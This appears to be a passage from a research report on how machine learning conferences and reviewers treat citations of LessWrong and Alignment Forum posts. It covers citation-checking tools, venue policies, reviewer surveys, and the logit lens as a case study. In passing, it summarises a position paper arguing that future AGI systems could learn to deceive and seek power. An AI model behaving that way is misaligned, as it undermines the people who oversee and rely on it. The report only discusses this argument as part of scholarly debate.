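A real post will probably pass these checks if someone can open it. GPTZero reports that it scanned 300 ICLR submissions and flagged 90 for references that seemed not to exist online. People then confirmed invented references in 50 of those, so the other 40 (44%) were false alarms. The company's figures don't show how many of the false alarms involved web pages, but about one in five of the references flagged in the *GhostCite* study were to non-academic sources.

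Changed titles could cause trouble too. Sakai and colleagues compared titles by their edit distance d, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one title into the other:

similarity = 1 − d / (length of the longer title)

They flagged a reference if no title in their databases had a similarity score of at least 0.9. janus's post was first called "Mysteries of mode collapse due to RLHF", and janus later shortened the title to "Mysteries of mode collapse". This removed 12 of its 38 characters, so the similarity between the two titles is 1 − 12/38, or about 0.68. A program with this threshold would fail to match a reference under the old title even if its database listed the post under the new one.

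Sakai's group considered only references that mentioned an ACL conference or arXiv, so their test left out most forum posts. They checked every flagged paper by hand and confirmed an invented reference in 5.45% of the papers with a single flag. They generally counted a reference as invented if they could find no such work, or if at least two details, such as title and authors, were wrong. Janus's change of title alone would not have met that standard.

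They argue against immediate penalties, partly because authors may have copied a bad entry from Google Scholar or a reference manager. This can happen with forum posts too, since users have found wrong titles in Google Scholar's entries for the EA Forum. NeurIPS told Fortune (2026) that wrong references in its 2025 papers don't necessarily invalidate the papers' content. But its 2026 handbook classifies invented citations as violations of the Code of Conduct.

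Authors can make a forum citation easier to verify by adding a web address and an archived copy. Nearly all the forum references in Bereska and Gavves's survey lack an address. Most would be easy to find by title, but a checker with hundreds of flagged entries might not look very hard. Because one unverifiable reference can now get a paper rejected, a cautious author might drop a minor forum citation.

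### A method that appeared on a forum a year earlier

Suppose a LessWrong user posts a new way to find the neurons that make a language model refuse requests, and tests it on one small model. A year later, a team submits a paper that applies the same method to ten larger models. By then, the post is well outside every venue's window for recent work.

If the team took the method from the post, they have to credit it. ACL and NeurIPS require authors to credit work that influenced them, and ICLR's Code of Ethics has the same effect. At ICML, subfield practice might determine whether the team should discuss a post they merely knew about, but it can hardly excuse them from naming the source of their method. The team should also explain what they added, in this case the test on ten models. ICLR wouldn't require them to compare their version with the original, but a NeurIPS or ACL reviewer could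 reasonably ask for that if the team had changed the method.

If the team had never seen the post, the venues differ more:

- ACL tells reviewers to point out the post so that the team can discuss it in the final version, but not to penalise them for missing it.
- ICLR's 2026 guide doesn't let a reviewer reject the paper because it lacks a comparison with the post, assuming that posts get the same treatment as arXiv papers. It is less clear whether a reviewer may still conclude that the method isn't new.
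- ICML asks reviewers whether including the missed work would change the paper's conclusions. The results on ten models would stand, but the claim to have invented the method would not.
- NeurIPS has no exemption for obscure or unreviewed papers. If the area chair counts the post as a paper, a reviewer can treat it as ordinary prior work and mark the submission down for lack of novelty.
- At TMLR, a reviewer could request that the team withdraw any claim to be first, and accept the paper once they had done so.

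Once a reviewer points out the post, the team can no longer say they didn't know about it, so they should cite it in the final version at any of these venues.

Reviewers usually can't tell whether a team hid its source or didn't know about the post. ACL tells reviewers to give authors the benefit of the doubt without requiring proof that they were unaware of the work, so a team that hid its source would normally be treated as leniently as an honest one. A reviewer might become suspicious if the paper used the post's unusual terms or its exact test prompts. Otherwise, venues rely on authors to be honest about their influences.

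A team could also use the post's method unknowingly if a language model suggested the idea without a source. Under ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for research and writing papers*, which applies to the 2027 conference, authors are responsible for any plagiarism a model produces. The policy's sample disclosure mentions checking a model's research ideas through a manual literature survey. A survey limited to academic databases would probably miss the forum post, so the team would also need to search the web.

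The rules change again if the team wrote the post. To keep submissions anonymous, NeurIPS lets authors leave out a public preprint of the same work, and ICLR's 2027 guidelines tell them not to refer explicitly to a nearly identical version on arXiv. The same reasoning would apply to a post that the paper expands. If an earlier post covers a related but different result, the team should cite it as if somebody else had written it.

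A reviewer may still come across the post. ICML reduces the chance of this by telling reviewers not to search for the submission itself and to read the paper before searching for related work. If the post and the paper overlap substantially, ACL wants the reviewer to report it, since the reviewer can't know whether one of the authors wrote the post or they copied it from someone else. Once the paper is accepted and its authors are named, they no longer have a reason not to cite their own post, but they have to remember to add the citation because the version the reviewers approved didn't include it.

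## How reviewers respond to forum sources

Venue rules leave most decisions about unreviewed sources to individual reviewers. The best figures on what reviewers do are from 2017 and concern preprints. More recent evidence comes from a small study of how machine learning researchers react to writing about AI safety, and from one forum post that became a conference paper after another conference reportedly rejected it. Public reviews that discuss a forum citation are very hard to find.

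### What language researchers told ACL in 2017

*Report on ACL Survey on Preprint Publishing and Reviewing* (Foster, Hearst et al., 2017) describes the results of a June 2017 survey of the ACL community about preprints. The survey received 623 complete responses, equal to about a fifth of ACL's membership. Only the 472 respondents who had reviewed for an ACL conference or workshop saw the questions about reviewing.

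When ACL asked these reviewers about very relevant preprints they know of, about 14% said they penalise a paper for not citing one, and 20% said they penalise a paper for not comparing its results with those in one. In both cases, around 40% comment on the omission without changing their recommendation, so a similar share presumably let it pass.

Reviewers were therefore stricter about missing comparisons than about missing citations, whereas venues' current rules are more lenient about comparisons. Perhaps reviewers were thinking of papers that claim the best results so far, since an omitted comparison could make that claim false.

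A minority of 14% can still matter because several people review each paper. If three reviewers all know the preprint and decide independently, the chance that at least one penalises a missing citation is 1 − 0.86³, or about 36%. For a missing comparison, it is about 49%. But reviewers can only penalise a paper for leaving out work they know about. If one reviewer in ten knew a particular forum post, and those who did behaved like ACL's reviewers, the chance of a penalty for not citing it would be about 4%.

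Some reviewers penalise papers that cite preprints extensively. Foster and colleagues learned this from written comments in their survey, so they can't give a percentage. One respondent objected to being asked to cite work that nobody had validated. Another feared that researchers would "publish any scrap of result on preprint servers" to claim priority over others. Most who wrote about citation wanted to discourage citing preprints except in very limited circumstances, though a few thought everything counts as prior work. Only 113 people left comments at the end of the survey, and they may have had stronger views than the other respondents.

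Among respondents who posted preprints at least sometimes, 47% often cited other people's preprints, compared with 11% of those who seldom or never posted any. Similarly, reviewers who write on the forums are probably more comfortable with forum citations than those who don't. If so, an author's chances depend partly on who reviews the paper.

The survey is old and covers only language research. At the time, 53% of respondents seldom or never posted preprints, and ACL had not yet introduced its 2018 citation rules. About half of the respondents wanted such guidelines. Preprints have since become routine, so the percentages may be quite different now. Forum posts also look less like papers than preprints do, so reviewers would probably be more forgiving of an author who missed a post and more suspicious of one who relied on it. The survey did not cover this.

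### Dislike of the format and dislike of the argument

A reviewer who objects to a forum citation may dislike forums or may find the cited argument weak. A small pilot study helps to separate these two reasons. Its organisers randomly chose machine learning researchers who had papers at NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR in 2021, and asked them to rate eight introductions to AI safety. Between 28 and 30 people rated each text or talk, on scales from 1 to 7, for how much they liked it, how far they agreed with it and how informative they found it. The table ranks the eight by the rough order the organisers reported, with an equals sign for ties.

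| Text or talk | Liked | Agreed with | Informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacob Steinhardt, "More is Different for AI" (opening posts) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Vael Gates, talk on what researchers think about AI | 2 | 2= | 2 |
| Sam Bowman, on why language researchers should engage with AI safety | 3= | 2= | 3 |
| John Schulman, "Frequent arguments about alignment" | 3= | 2= | 4= |
| Stuart Russell, "Of Myths and Moonshine" | 3= | 2= | 4= |
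| Paul Christiano, talk on current alignment work | 6= | Not reported | 4= |
| Ajeya Cotra, "Why alignment could be hard with modern deep learning" | 6= | 6= | 4= |
| Joe Carlsmith, talk on existential risk from power-seeking AI | 8 | 6= | 8 |

None of the eight is a peer-reviewed paper. Steinhardt's posts, which he wrote for his own blog and also put on LessWrong, came first on all three measures. Schulman's Alignment Forum post did reasonably well. Talks ranked both near the top and at the bottom. Format alone therefore doesn't explain the ratings.

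The recurring criticisms were mostly about content and authorship. Participants wanted to hear from AI researchers and see empirical evidence. They disliked philosophical approaches, speculation and an emphasis on fear or existential risk. The organisers' list of common complaints doesn't include a lack of peer review. Participants ranked Cotra's essay low for liking and agreement but thought it about as informative as Schulman's and Russell's. Such a reader might accept a citation to Cotra as the source of an argument but not as support for its conclusion.

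A commenter on the study pointed out that the two texts most direct about existential risk, Cotra's and Carlsmith's, were also unpopular. The ratings may therefore partly measure how welcome a conclusion was. The same people read all eight texts in a set order, so an early text could have affected how they judged later ones. Because the organisers asked for opinions of introductory material, a participant who enjoyed Steinhardt's posts might still object to them in a reference list.

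Some people also dislike the forums themselves, including some who take alignment seriously. *Arguing about LessWrong's engagement with external academic* collects a public dispute that began when Dylan Hadfield-Menell, an AI safety academic, criticised LessWrong on Twitter, partly for its jargon. He posted a new thread every day for five days. Much of the argument was with Oliver Habryka, a site administrator, over how welcoming LessWrong is to outside researchers, and they used its treatment of Hadfield-Menell's own research as a test case. Since he works on AI safety, his complaint can't be a simple rejection of the subject. But he was criticising a website in public, and a reviewer with the same opinion might still judge a particular post on its merits.

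### A forum post that became an ICLR paper

*The alignment problem from a deep learning perspective* (Ngo, 2022), dated 11 August 2022, makes the case for worrying about misaligned artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could match or surpass people at a wide range of important tasks. Ngo wrote it for readers who already knew machine learning. It walks through an imagined training process, an approach he took from an earlier report by Cotra, probably her July 2022 post about a model called Alex. It appeared on LessWrong and the EA Forum, and Ngo later reworked it as a paper with Lawrence Chan and Sören Mindermann.

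ICML reportedly rejected the paper in 2023. The accounts come from Richard Ngo, one of its authors, and a sympathetic blogger; ICML's side isn't public. A Reddit thread, *Richard Ngo submits rationalist mythology as ICML conference paper, whines on twitter*, quotes Ngo's tweet about the reasons he was given. He wrote that ICML accepted position papers in principle but had found this one's main concerns too speculative and called it "unpublishable" without more "objectively established technical work". The newsletter essay *Alignment, Goals, and The Gut-Head Gap* adds that the reviewers liked the paper but the chair overruled them. The essay's writer did not co-author the paper but had comments from Mindermann on a draft.

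If these accounts are accurate, the objection was to the paper's evidence, and nobody involved is reported to have mentioned the forum. Reviewers could easily have found the original post, which had the same title and Ngo's name on it. The decision is also debatable under ICML's criteria as the Reddit thread quotes them. Reviewers were to judge results by how far the authors had objectively established them "and/or" by their potential impact. A chair who stressed objective support would reject a speculative position paper, but one who stressed potential impact could accept it.

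The thread's opening post describes the paper as old LessWrong beliefs dressed up in academic language, and one commenter finds it ominous that the reviewers might have approved. Nothing in the thread identifies the posters as ICML reviewers, so it shows only that some onlookers thought the paper's forum origin discredited it.

ICLR accepted *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2024) for its 2024 conference. The main claim at the start of the conference version is more cautious than the one in the forum post. In the post, Ngo predicted that without substantial action AGIs "will likely" pursue goals that are very undesirable for people. In the conference abstract, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann describe the work as a position paper about the technical difficulty of training "hypothetical AGI systems" to pursue goals that match human interests, and write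 that such systems "could" learn to deceive and to seek power.

The conference abstract also omits a sentence from the preprint's abstract, which warned that misaligned AGIs might irreversibly undermine human control over the world. One Twitter user suggested that this line hadn't helped at ICML. The line is in the abstract of the preprint's 2025 revision, so the authors evidently still stood by it. They may have left it out because they expected reviewers to dislike it, because a reviewer asked for the change, or because they wanted a shorter abstract.

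The different outcomes don't show that ICLR is more open to forum ideas than ICML. The paper had changed between submissions, different people judged it, and committees often disagree even about identical submissions. Acceptance also has limited meaning for a position paper. ICLR's reviewers could judge whether the argument was clear and worth discussing, but they couldn't check a prediction about systems that didn't exist.

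A similar paper would probably be easier to publish now. ICML introduced a track for position papers in 2024, and NeurIPS added one in 2025. The NeurIPS track received 657 submissions, of which 140 (21%) were desk-rejected. NeurIPS asked for papers that would prompt productive and civil discussion of timely topics, which an argument can do without new experiments.

### Public reviews

A search in October 2026 found no public review in which a reviewer objects to a paper's citation of a forum post or asks for one to be added. The closest example is the sample review in ICLR's 2026 guide, where the reviewer objects to relying on a workshop paper with known faults. The objection concerns an unreviewed claim but does not involve the forums.

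Two alignment papers from NeurIPS 2020 give some idea of what reviewers raise instead. Both are about side effects, the unnecessary damage that an AI agent may cause while doing its task, and both have authors who post on the forums. Alexander Turner, the lead author of the steering post, also led *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020), which tests a method that penalises an agent for changing its ability to pursue other goals. One reviewer raised the score from 7 to 8 after reading the authors' reply. In its summary of the discussion, NeurIPS told the authors that the experiments were significant and novel but the theory was unclear, and asked them to explain better how the paper related to earlier work, without naming any work they had missed.

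Ngo co-authored the second paper, *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020). Some reviewers initially worried that the paper tested its method only in grid worlds (very simple simulated environments made of squares) and that the method needed simple rewards. According to the NeurIPS summary, the authors' response satisfied them. Such summaries cover the main points of a discussion, so they would probably leave out a minor complaint about a reference.

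ICLR is the best place for a larger search, since it publishes the reviews of rejected papers as well as accepted ones. The search could begin with the reviews of Ngo's paper, of Kirk and colleagues' tests of mode collapse, and of the grokking paper that grew out of Nanda and Lieberum's post. A wider search would need to look for "blog post" as well as the names of the two sites, because a reviewer who dislikes a source may not name it. It should also record requests for forum citations separately from objections to them, because a reviewer who asks for a forum post to be cited may have written it, and many researchers suspect that citing a reviewer's work helps a paper.

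### Objections that leave no trace

Most conferences publish fewer reviews of rejected papers than ICLR does, which makes objections look rarer than they are. Suppose researchers write 100 papers that draw on forum posts, and remove the citation from 50 of them before submitting because they expect trouble. Reviewers object to the citation in 10 of the other 50. The conference rejects 8 of those 10 papers and 22 of the remaining 40, and publishes reviews only for the 20 it accepts. The published reviews would show objections to 2 of 20 papers (10%), when reviewers had objected to 10 of the 50 submitted with the citation (20%).

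In an invented example, published reviews contain objections to 2 of 20 papers that cite a post, or 10%. The true rate among all submitted papers that cite one is 10 of 50, or 20%. Another 50 papers removed a citation because their authors expected an objection. If half of those authors were right, the rate without self-censorship would have been 35 of 100, or 35%. Even publishing every review would correct only part of the error.

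Reviewers' requests for forum citations can also be hard to see, because the final reference list doesn't show which posts a reviewer suggested. ICLR's public record often includes both the submitted and the revised paper, so researchers could compare the two reference lists and check the reviews for an explanation. To learn about citations removed before submission, they would have to ask the authors or find an earlier draft.

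## Why authors leave forum sources uncited

An author who doesn't cite a forum post may never have seen it, may prefer to cite a later paper, or may expect reviewers to object. Readers can't tell which from the reference list alone. The logit lens is a good first case to examine because anyone who uses the name has an obvious source to credit, nostalgebraist's 2020 post that introduced it.

### Ten papers that use the logit lens

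A small test made for this report in late 2026 covers ten papers, including *PatchLens* and *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, both mentioned earlier. The ten are all the research papers, excluding surveys and textbooks, on the first page of results from two arXiv searches for "logit lens", one going back to January 2026 and the other to January 2025.

The other eight put the method to quite different uses:

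- Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, ask when findings about an open model also hold for a closed one. All eight authors work at Meta.
- Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, use the lens to estimate when a model settles on an answer while it is still writing out its reasoning. The lens and the written text agreed on whether the model had reached the answer at only 61.9% of steps.
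- Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, look for intermediate results inside a model that reasons without writing its steps down.
- *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models* (2026) is concerned with running the lens on models too large for existing software.
- *What do your logits know?* (2026) compares the information in a model's final scores, its lens readings and its full internal state.
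- *Do LLMs Need to Think in One Language?* (2025) relates the language a model uses internally to how well it performs.
- *The Point, the Vision and the Text* (2025) applies the lens to models that take three-dimensional scans as input.
- *LogitLens4LLMs* (2025) presents software for using the lens on newer models.

| Paper | Year | Credit where the paper explains or introduces the lens | Result |
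|---|---|---|---|
| Chlenski and colleagues | 2026 | nostalgebraist, 2020 | Original post |
| Li and colleagues | 2026 | The LessWrong post, and *LogitLens4LLMs* | Original post and a later paper |
| Liang and Pan | 2026 | nostalgebraist, 2020 | Original post |
| *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models* | 2026 | nostalgebraist, 2020 | Original post |
| *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* | 2026 | nostalgebraist, 2020 | Original post |
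| *What do your logits know?* | 2026 | nostalgebraist, 2020 | Original post |
| *PatchLens* | 2026 | A number, not traced to its entry | Unresolved |
| *Do LLMs Need to Think in One Language?* | 2025 | A number, not traced to its entry | Unresolved |
| *LogitLens4LLMs* | 2025 | A number, not traced to its entry | Unresolved |
| *The Point, the Vision and the Text* | 2025 | None in the passage | Unresolved |

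At least six of the ten papers credit the post. The other four might too, since the test did not establish that any of them cites only a later source or nothing at all. Five of the six were counted from a name and year in the text, without checking their reference lists. The sixth, by Li and colleagues, gives the post's title and LessWrong address in its reference list.

The three numbered citations may or may not refer to the post. *LogitLens4LLMs* cites one source for the "original Logit Lens concept" and another for the tuned lens, so the first is probably the post. *Do LLMs Need to Think in One Language?* explains the method in nearly the same notation as Belrose and colleagues' tuned lens paper, so it could be citing that paper.

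A paper can also seem to omit a source that it cites elsewhere. In their methods section, Li and colleagues cite two works on linear probes, a different technique, for the tuned lens. Someone who read only that sentence would conclude that they had left out Belrose and colleagues, whose paper they cite correctly two pages earlier. The scan paper may likewise credit nostalgebraist outside the appendix passage that explains the lens.

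The test probably makes crediting look more common than it is. The search term was the post's own name for the method, and authors who know the name are more likely to know where it came from. The search would have missed a paper that projects hidden states onto the vocabulary without calling this a logit lens. The post is also unusually famous, and the rate for obscure posts could be far lower. Even if the six papers were a random sample, finding that all six credit the post would be compatible with a true rate as low as 61%.

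Five texts that fall outside the rule show a similar pattern. Four credit the post, including the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) cites it together with a 2022 paper by Geva and others, and *LLM Microscope* (2025) cites it alone. *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* (2025) follows nostalgebraist in using states from before normalisation, a technical detail for which a general source on the lens might not have worked as well.

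The exception is *A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models* (2025), which cites the tuned lens paper instead of the post when it explains the logit lens. It also wrongly calls the logit lens "supervised", although the original method involves no training. Someone who had learned about both lenses from the tuned lens paper could easily make that mistake, though it may simply be a slip.

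### Complaints about missing citations

A complaint counts as a documented omission here only if it includes a reference to a dated forum post, an exact description of what the paper has in common with it, and the authors' reply or an attempt to get one. No complaint found for this report meets all three.

In the 2026 dispute that began with Dylan Hadfield-Menell's criticism of LessWrong, Arun Jose complained that academics who move into alignment often skip even a basic literature review. He later explained that he meant papers by people who had started in the last couple of years, but he didn't name a paper or a post.

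The most precise complaint in that dispute was Hadfield-Menell's, about how a paper from the LessWrong community cited his own work. Oliver Habryka had offered the paper, a 2018 workshop paper by Ryan Carey, as an example of the community taking Hadfield-Menell's research seriously. Carey wrote that the paper relaxes an assumption in earlier work to allow for a robot with a mistaken model of what people want. Hadfield-Menell pointed out that a 2017 paper he wrote with Smitha Milli, which Carey cites, had already analysed mistaken models. This complaint is about a misleading citation rather than a missing one, and even it would fail the third condition, because Carey did not reply in the exchange.

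The clearest omissions are by researchers who didn't cite their own posts, such as Turner with the steering post and Sharkey with the interim report on sparse autoencoders. They certainly knew the posts, and they had little reason to complain about the missing citations.

The lack of documented cases doesn't show that omissions are rare. A forum author who feels overlooked can email the paper's authors, who can add the citation in the next arXiv version without explaining why. Many forum authors wouldn't notice the paper.

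### Posts that authors never find

Researchers can easily miss relevant work, even when they know the field well. David Manheim, co-author of the Goodhart paper, has said that he put a paper on "dynamic safety envelopes" on arXiv without realising that Paul Christiano and others had already superseded it. He now thinks he shouldn't have posted it. He didn't say whether the earlier work was on a forum, but he was an active forum user, and an outsider would have been less likely to find it.

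Authors who rely on academic databases to find related work would miss forum posts that a web search would find. In a 2022 forum discussion, a former research consultant who wrote evidence summaries for government and industry said that anything missing from Google Scholar and publication databases "was almost always excluded". Another commenter thought that putting posts on arXiv was pointless, because a search for an AI safety topic already brings up LessWrong and the Alignment Forum first. Both could be right, since the first was describing academic databases and the second was probably describing an ordinary web search.

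Better citation tools would help only people who have already found the post. When users asked for a button that exports a reference, Neel Nanda said it would be mildly useful, but much less so unless Google Scholar also indexed the posts. An administrator was willing to accept the feature if somebody wrote it. Many posts also give a username where a reference needs an author's name. Another user suggested telling writers that they are more likely to be cited under their real names. The logit lens post by nostalgebraist is a counterexample, but few pseudonymous writers are as well known.

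### Waiting for a paper version

Some authors may leave out a forum post because they prefer to cite a paper based on it. In 2022 the AI researcher Jan Brauner urged forum authors to put their more paper-like posts on arXiv, where they would be easier to find and could collect citations. He thought citing an arXiv paper would make a machine learning paper more credible than citing a forum post would. He also suspected that someone could build a little on a post and claim the whole idea as their own, because forum posts might not count as prior work.

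Brauner thought that a submission might take less than an hour, and that exporting the post as a PDF would sometimes be enough. But when Nanda submitted a printout of the web page for the grokking post, arXiv refused it. He then paid about $200 to have the post converted to LaTeX, and arXiv refused that version too, without giving a reason.

Dan Hendrycks, another AI safety researcher, blamed the format for the first refusal. He said that Tom Dietterich, an arXiv moderator, apparently liked the content. The second refusal counts against that explanation, because by then the post looked much more like a paper. Nanda concluded that moving a post to arXiv took more effort than Brauner had described, though it might still be worth doing.

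The refusals left the forum post as the only source to cite for the analysis until the reworked paper came out about five months later. Authors who avoided forum citations would have had nothing to cite during that time, but it isn't known whether any paper left the post out for this reason.

Other people had mixed results with arXiv. It also refused a PDF of the post series "Intro to Brain-Like AGI Safety", so its author put it on another research archive. He didn't know whether the layout, the casual tone or the subject was the reason. But Manheim had no trouble with the Goodhart paper, which listed no affiliation for him, and another commenter got a Word document accepted by making it look like LaTeX. So the claim in the same discussion that arXiv's moderators especially dislike independent researchers seems too strong.

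Many posts will never have a paper version. Hendrycks suggested that content that took less than 300 hours to create probably doesn't belong on arXiv. Manheim estimated that discussing the Goodhart post and turning it into a paper took only half that time, so a strict reading of this rule would have excluded the paper. The rule might satisfy arXiv's moderators, but it would leave many useful short posts with no other citable form.

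### Reviewers and reputation

One commenter on Brauner's proposal said it can be useful to share research without seeming to belong to "a somewhat weird group like LW or AF folks". This is a reason to avoid naming the forum, however good the post is. The evidence is indirect, since nobody in the discussions covered here admitted to removing a forum citation for fear of reviewers.

Hadfield-Menell described a reaction that authors might fear. He said many machine learning researchers engaged only superficially with one of his papers because it "dared to cite Bostrom" and took ideas from Nick Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Steve Omohundro seriously. If he is right, the paper lost some attention because of its association with these thinkers, even without a forum link. But this was his impression of other researchers' motives, and they might have given different reasons.

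If alignment researchers are as reluctant to cite grey literature as the software engineering researchers Kamei and colleagues surveyed, fear of reviewers could explain many omissions. The logit lens test is consistent with this, since authors may find it easier to cite a post that dozens of other papers have cited, and a preprint doesn't have to satisfy a reviewer. Li and colleagues, for example, label their paper a preprint, so a later conference version could still drop the post.

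### Academics who stay away from LessWrong

Hadfield-Menell began with an anecdote about an economist who wrote an early alignment paper and then posted about it on LessWrong. The paper had the form "if X, then Y". By Hadfield-Menell's account, commenters ignored the reasoning and kept objecting that X was false, and as far as he knows the economist never worked on alignment again. Habryka, the site administrator, asked for a link so that people could judge for themselves. Hadfield-Menell wouldn't identify the economist, and Habryka guessed that the story was misleading.

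Hadfield-Menell has worked on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a mathematical model of a robot that tries to serve a person's goals without being sure what they are. He sees CIRL as a language for analysing alignment problems. He said that for ten years people from LessWrong sought him out at his lab and at conferences to argue that it didn't solve alignment, though he had never claimed it did. He decided not to post on the site because he expected the same argument there.

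Habryka replied that LessWrong had discussed CIRL in more than 100 posts and at least 500 comments. He said he had spent over 50 hours on it and had read the paper more than five times. He thought people were mostly responding to Stuart Russell, Hadfield-Menell's better-known co-author, who had publicly made much broader claims for the approach. He found it odd to criticise a site for misunderstanding an idea without ever having explained it there. He also argued that academia had been far more hostile to outsiders, and that trying to publish there on existential risk from AI before 2022 had been "absolute hell".

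Lawrence Chan, who had studied in the same research group as Hadfield-Menell, agreed with parts of both accounts. He thought LessWrong users had discussed CIRL a great deal but not very charitably, and guessed that the typical commenter hadn't read the paper. But he said machine learning reviewers and academic authors often made the same mistake about CIRL, and that many papers cite work their authors evidently haven't read. Habryka later acknowledged that people had engaged little with Hadfield-Menell's own view of the paper, and called that sad.

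This testimony is about how people treated one another, and most of it bears only indirectly on citation. Someone who avoids a site will see fewer of its posts, and so could unintentionally leave out relevant ones. Hadfield-Menell addressed citation directly, saying that this kind of behaviour affects "how much I cite LW" and whether he recommends the site to students. He didn't say that he had ever used a post without crediting it, and citing the forums less could mean relying on them less.

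He also gave the reason that he couldn't tell what standard a good LessWrong post is supposed to meet. Readers know that reviewers have checked a conference paper against some standard. An academic who doesn't know a forum's regular writers has to judge each post from scratch, so citing a paper takes less effort.

Distance from the community doesn't stop everyone from citing forum posts. The papers in the logit lens test that credit nostalgebraist include some with authors at Meta, Fujitsu and Peking University. Affiliation is weak evidence of whether someone reads LessWrong, but these authors could have learned about the post from other papers. A post may need readers on the forum to become known, but after that authors can cite it without visiting the site.

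### Ideas learned in conversation

Some ideas circulate for years before anyone writes them down. Chan said that Hadfield-Menell had explained his view of CIRL to him in person several times, starting in about 2017, but had never written it up. Chan thought that many of the group's ideas from that period were never written up either. Manheim and Scott Garrabrant also discussed Goodhart's law in person before Garrabrant published his post.

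Someone who picks up an idea in conversation may not know that a post exists, or may remember a colleague as the source. For example, one of the clearest written versions of Hadfield-Menell's view of CIRL is a forum post by Rohin Shah, who had been in the same group. A researcher who heard the idea from Hadfield-Menell would have good reason to credit him, but Shah's post would be the easiest source to cite.

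Such a researcher could thank Hadfield-Menell in the acknowledgments, cite Shah, do both or do neither. Someone counting citations in reference lists would record an omission in two of those four cases, although in one of them the paper thanks Hadfield-Menell, who had the idea. Venues expect authors to credit what influenced them, but they can't enforce this for a conversation that nobody recorded. Interviewing authors would be the best way to find out how often this happens, though people forget where they first heard things.

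### References suggested by language models

Authors may also miss posts because they ask a language model for references. *Large Language Models Reflect Human Citation Patterns with a Heightened Citation Bias* (Algaba, Mazijn and colleagues, 2024) tested which references models suggest from memory. The researchers took 166 papers from four AI conferences, with 3,066 references between them, and removed the reference lists but kept the citation numbers in the introductions. They then asked GPT-4 to supply a reference for each number, and ran the test five times.

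About 64% of the suggestions matched an entry in Semantic Scholar, a database of academic papers. The model suggested the same work the authors had cited only about 7% of the time, or 13% where the marker pointed to a single identifiable reference. The suggestions that existed had a median citation count 1,326 higher than the works the authors cited. The gap remained after Algaba and colleagues accounted for publication year, title length, number of authors and venue. They found similar results for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5.

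A bias of this kind could easily keep forum posts from being cited. Suppose an idea appears in a post with 15 citations and later in a survey with 1,500. A model that favours famous sources would tend to suggest the survey, and an author who accepted the suggestion would leave out the post without having seen it. If many authors did this, the survey's lead in citations would grow, and later models would favour it even more.

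But the study doesn't measure this effect, and its method would hide part of it. Algaba and colleagues counted a suggested reference as real only if they could match it in Semantic Scholar, and 5,178 of the 14,554 suggestions had no match. Most of those were presumably invented, but a real forum post missing from the database would also have gone unmatched.

Citation counts may also be a poor guide to how well a model recalls forum posts. Models are trained on web text, where a popular post can appear many times in discussions and links even if few papers cite it. A model might therefore recall "Simulators" better than its academic citations suggest, but would recall a careful post that few people discussed less well than its citations suggest. The models in the study are old and did not search the web. A current model with web search might find posts that an academic database leaves out,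 so the overall effect could go in either direction.

A direct test would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could collect passages that cite forum posts, remove the citations and ask a current model to fill them in, once from memory and once with web search. For each passage, they would record whether the model named the post, a later paper or a source that doesn't exist. They would repeat the test on passages citing papers as old and as rarely cited as the posts, to separate a bias against forums from a bias against obscure work in general.
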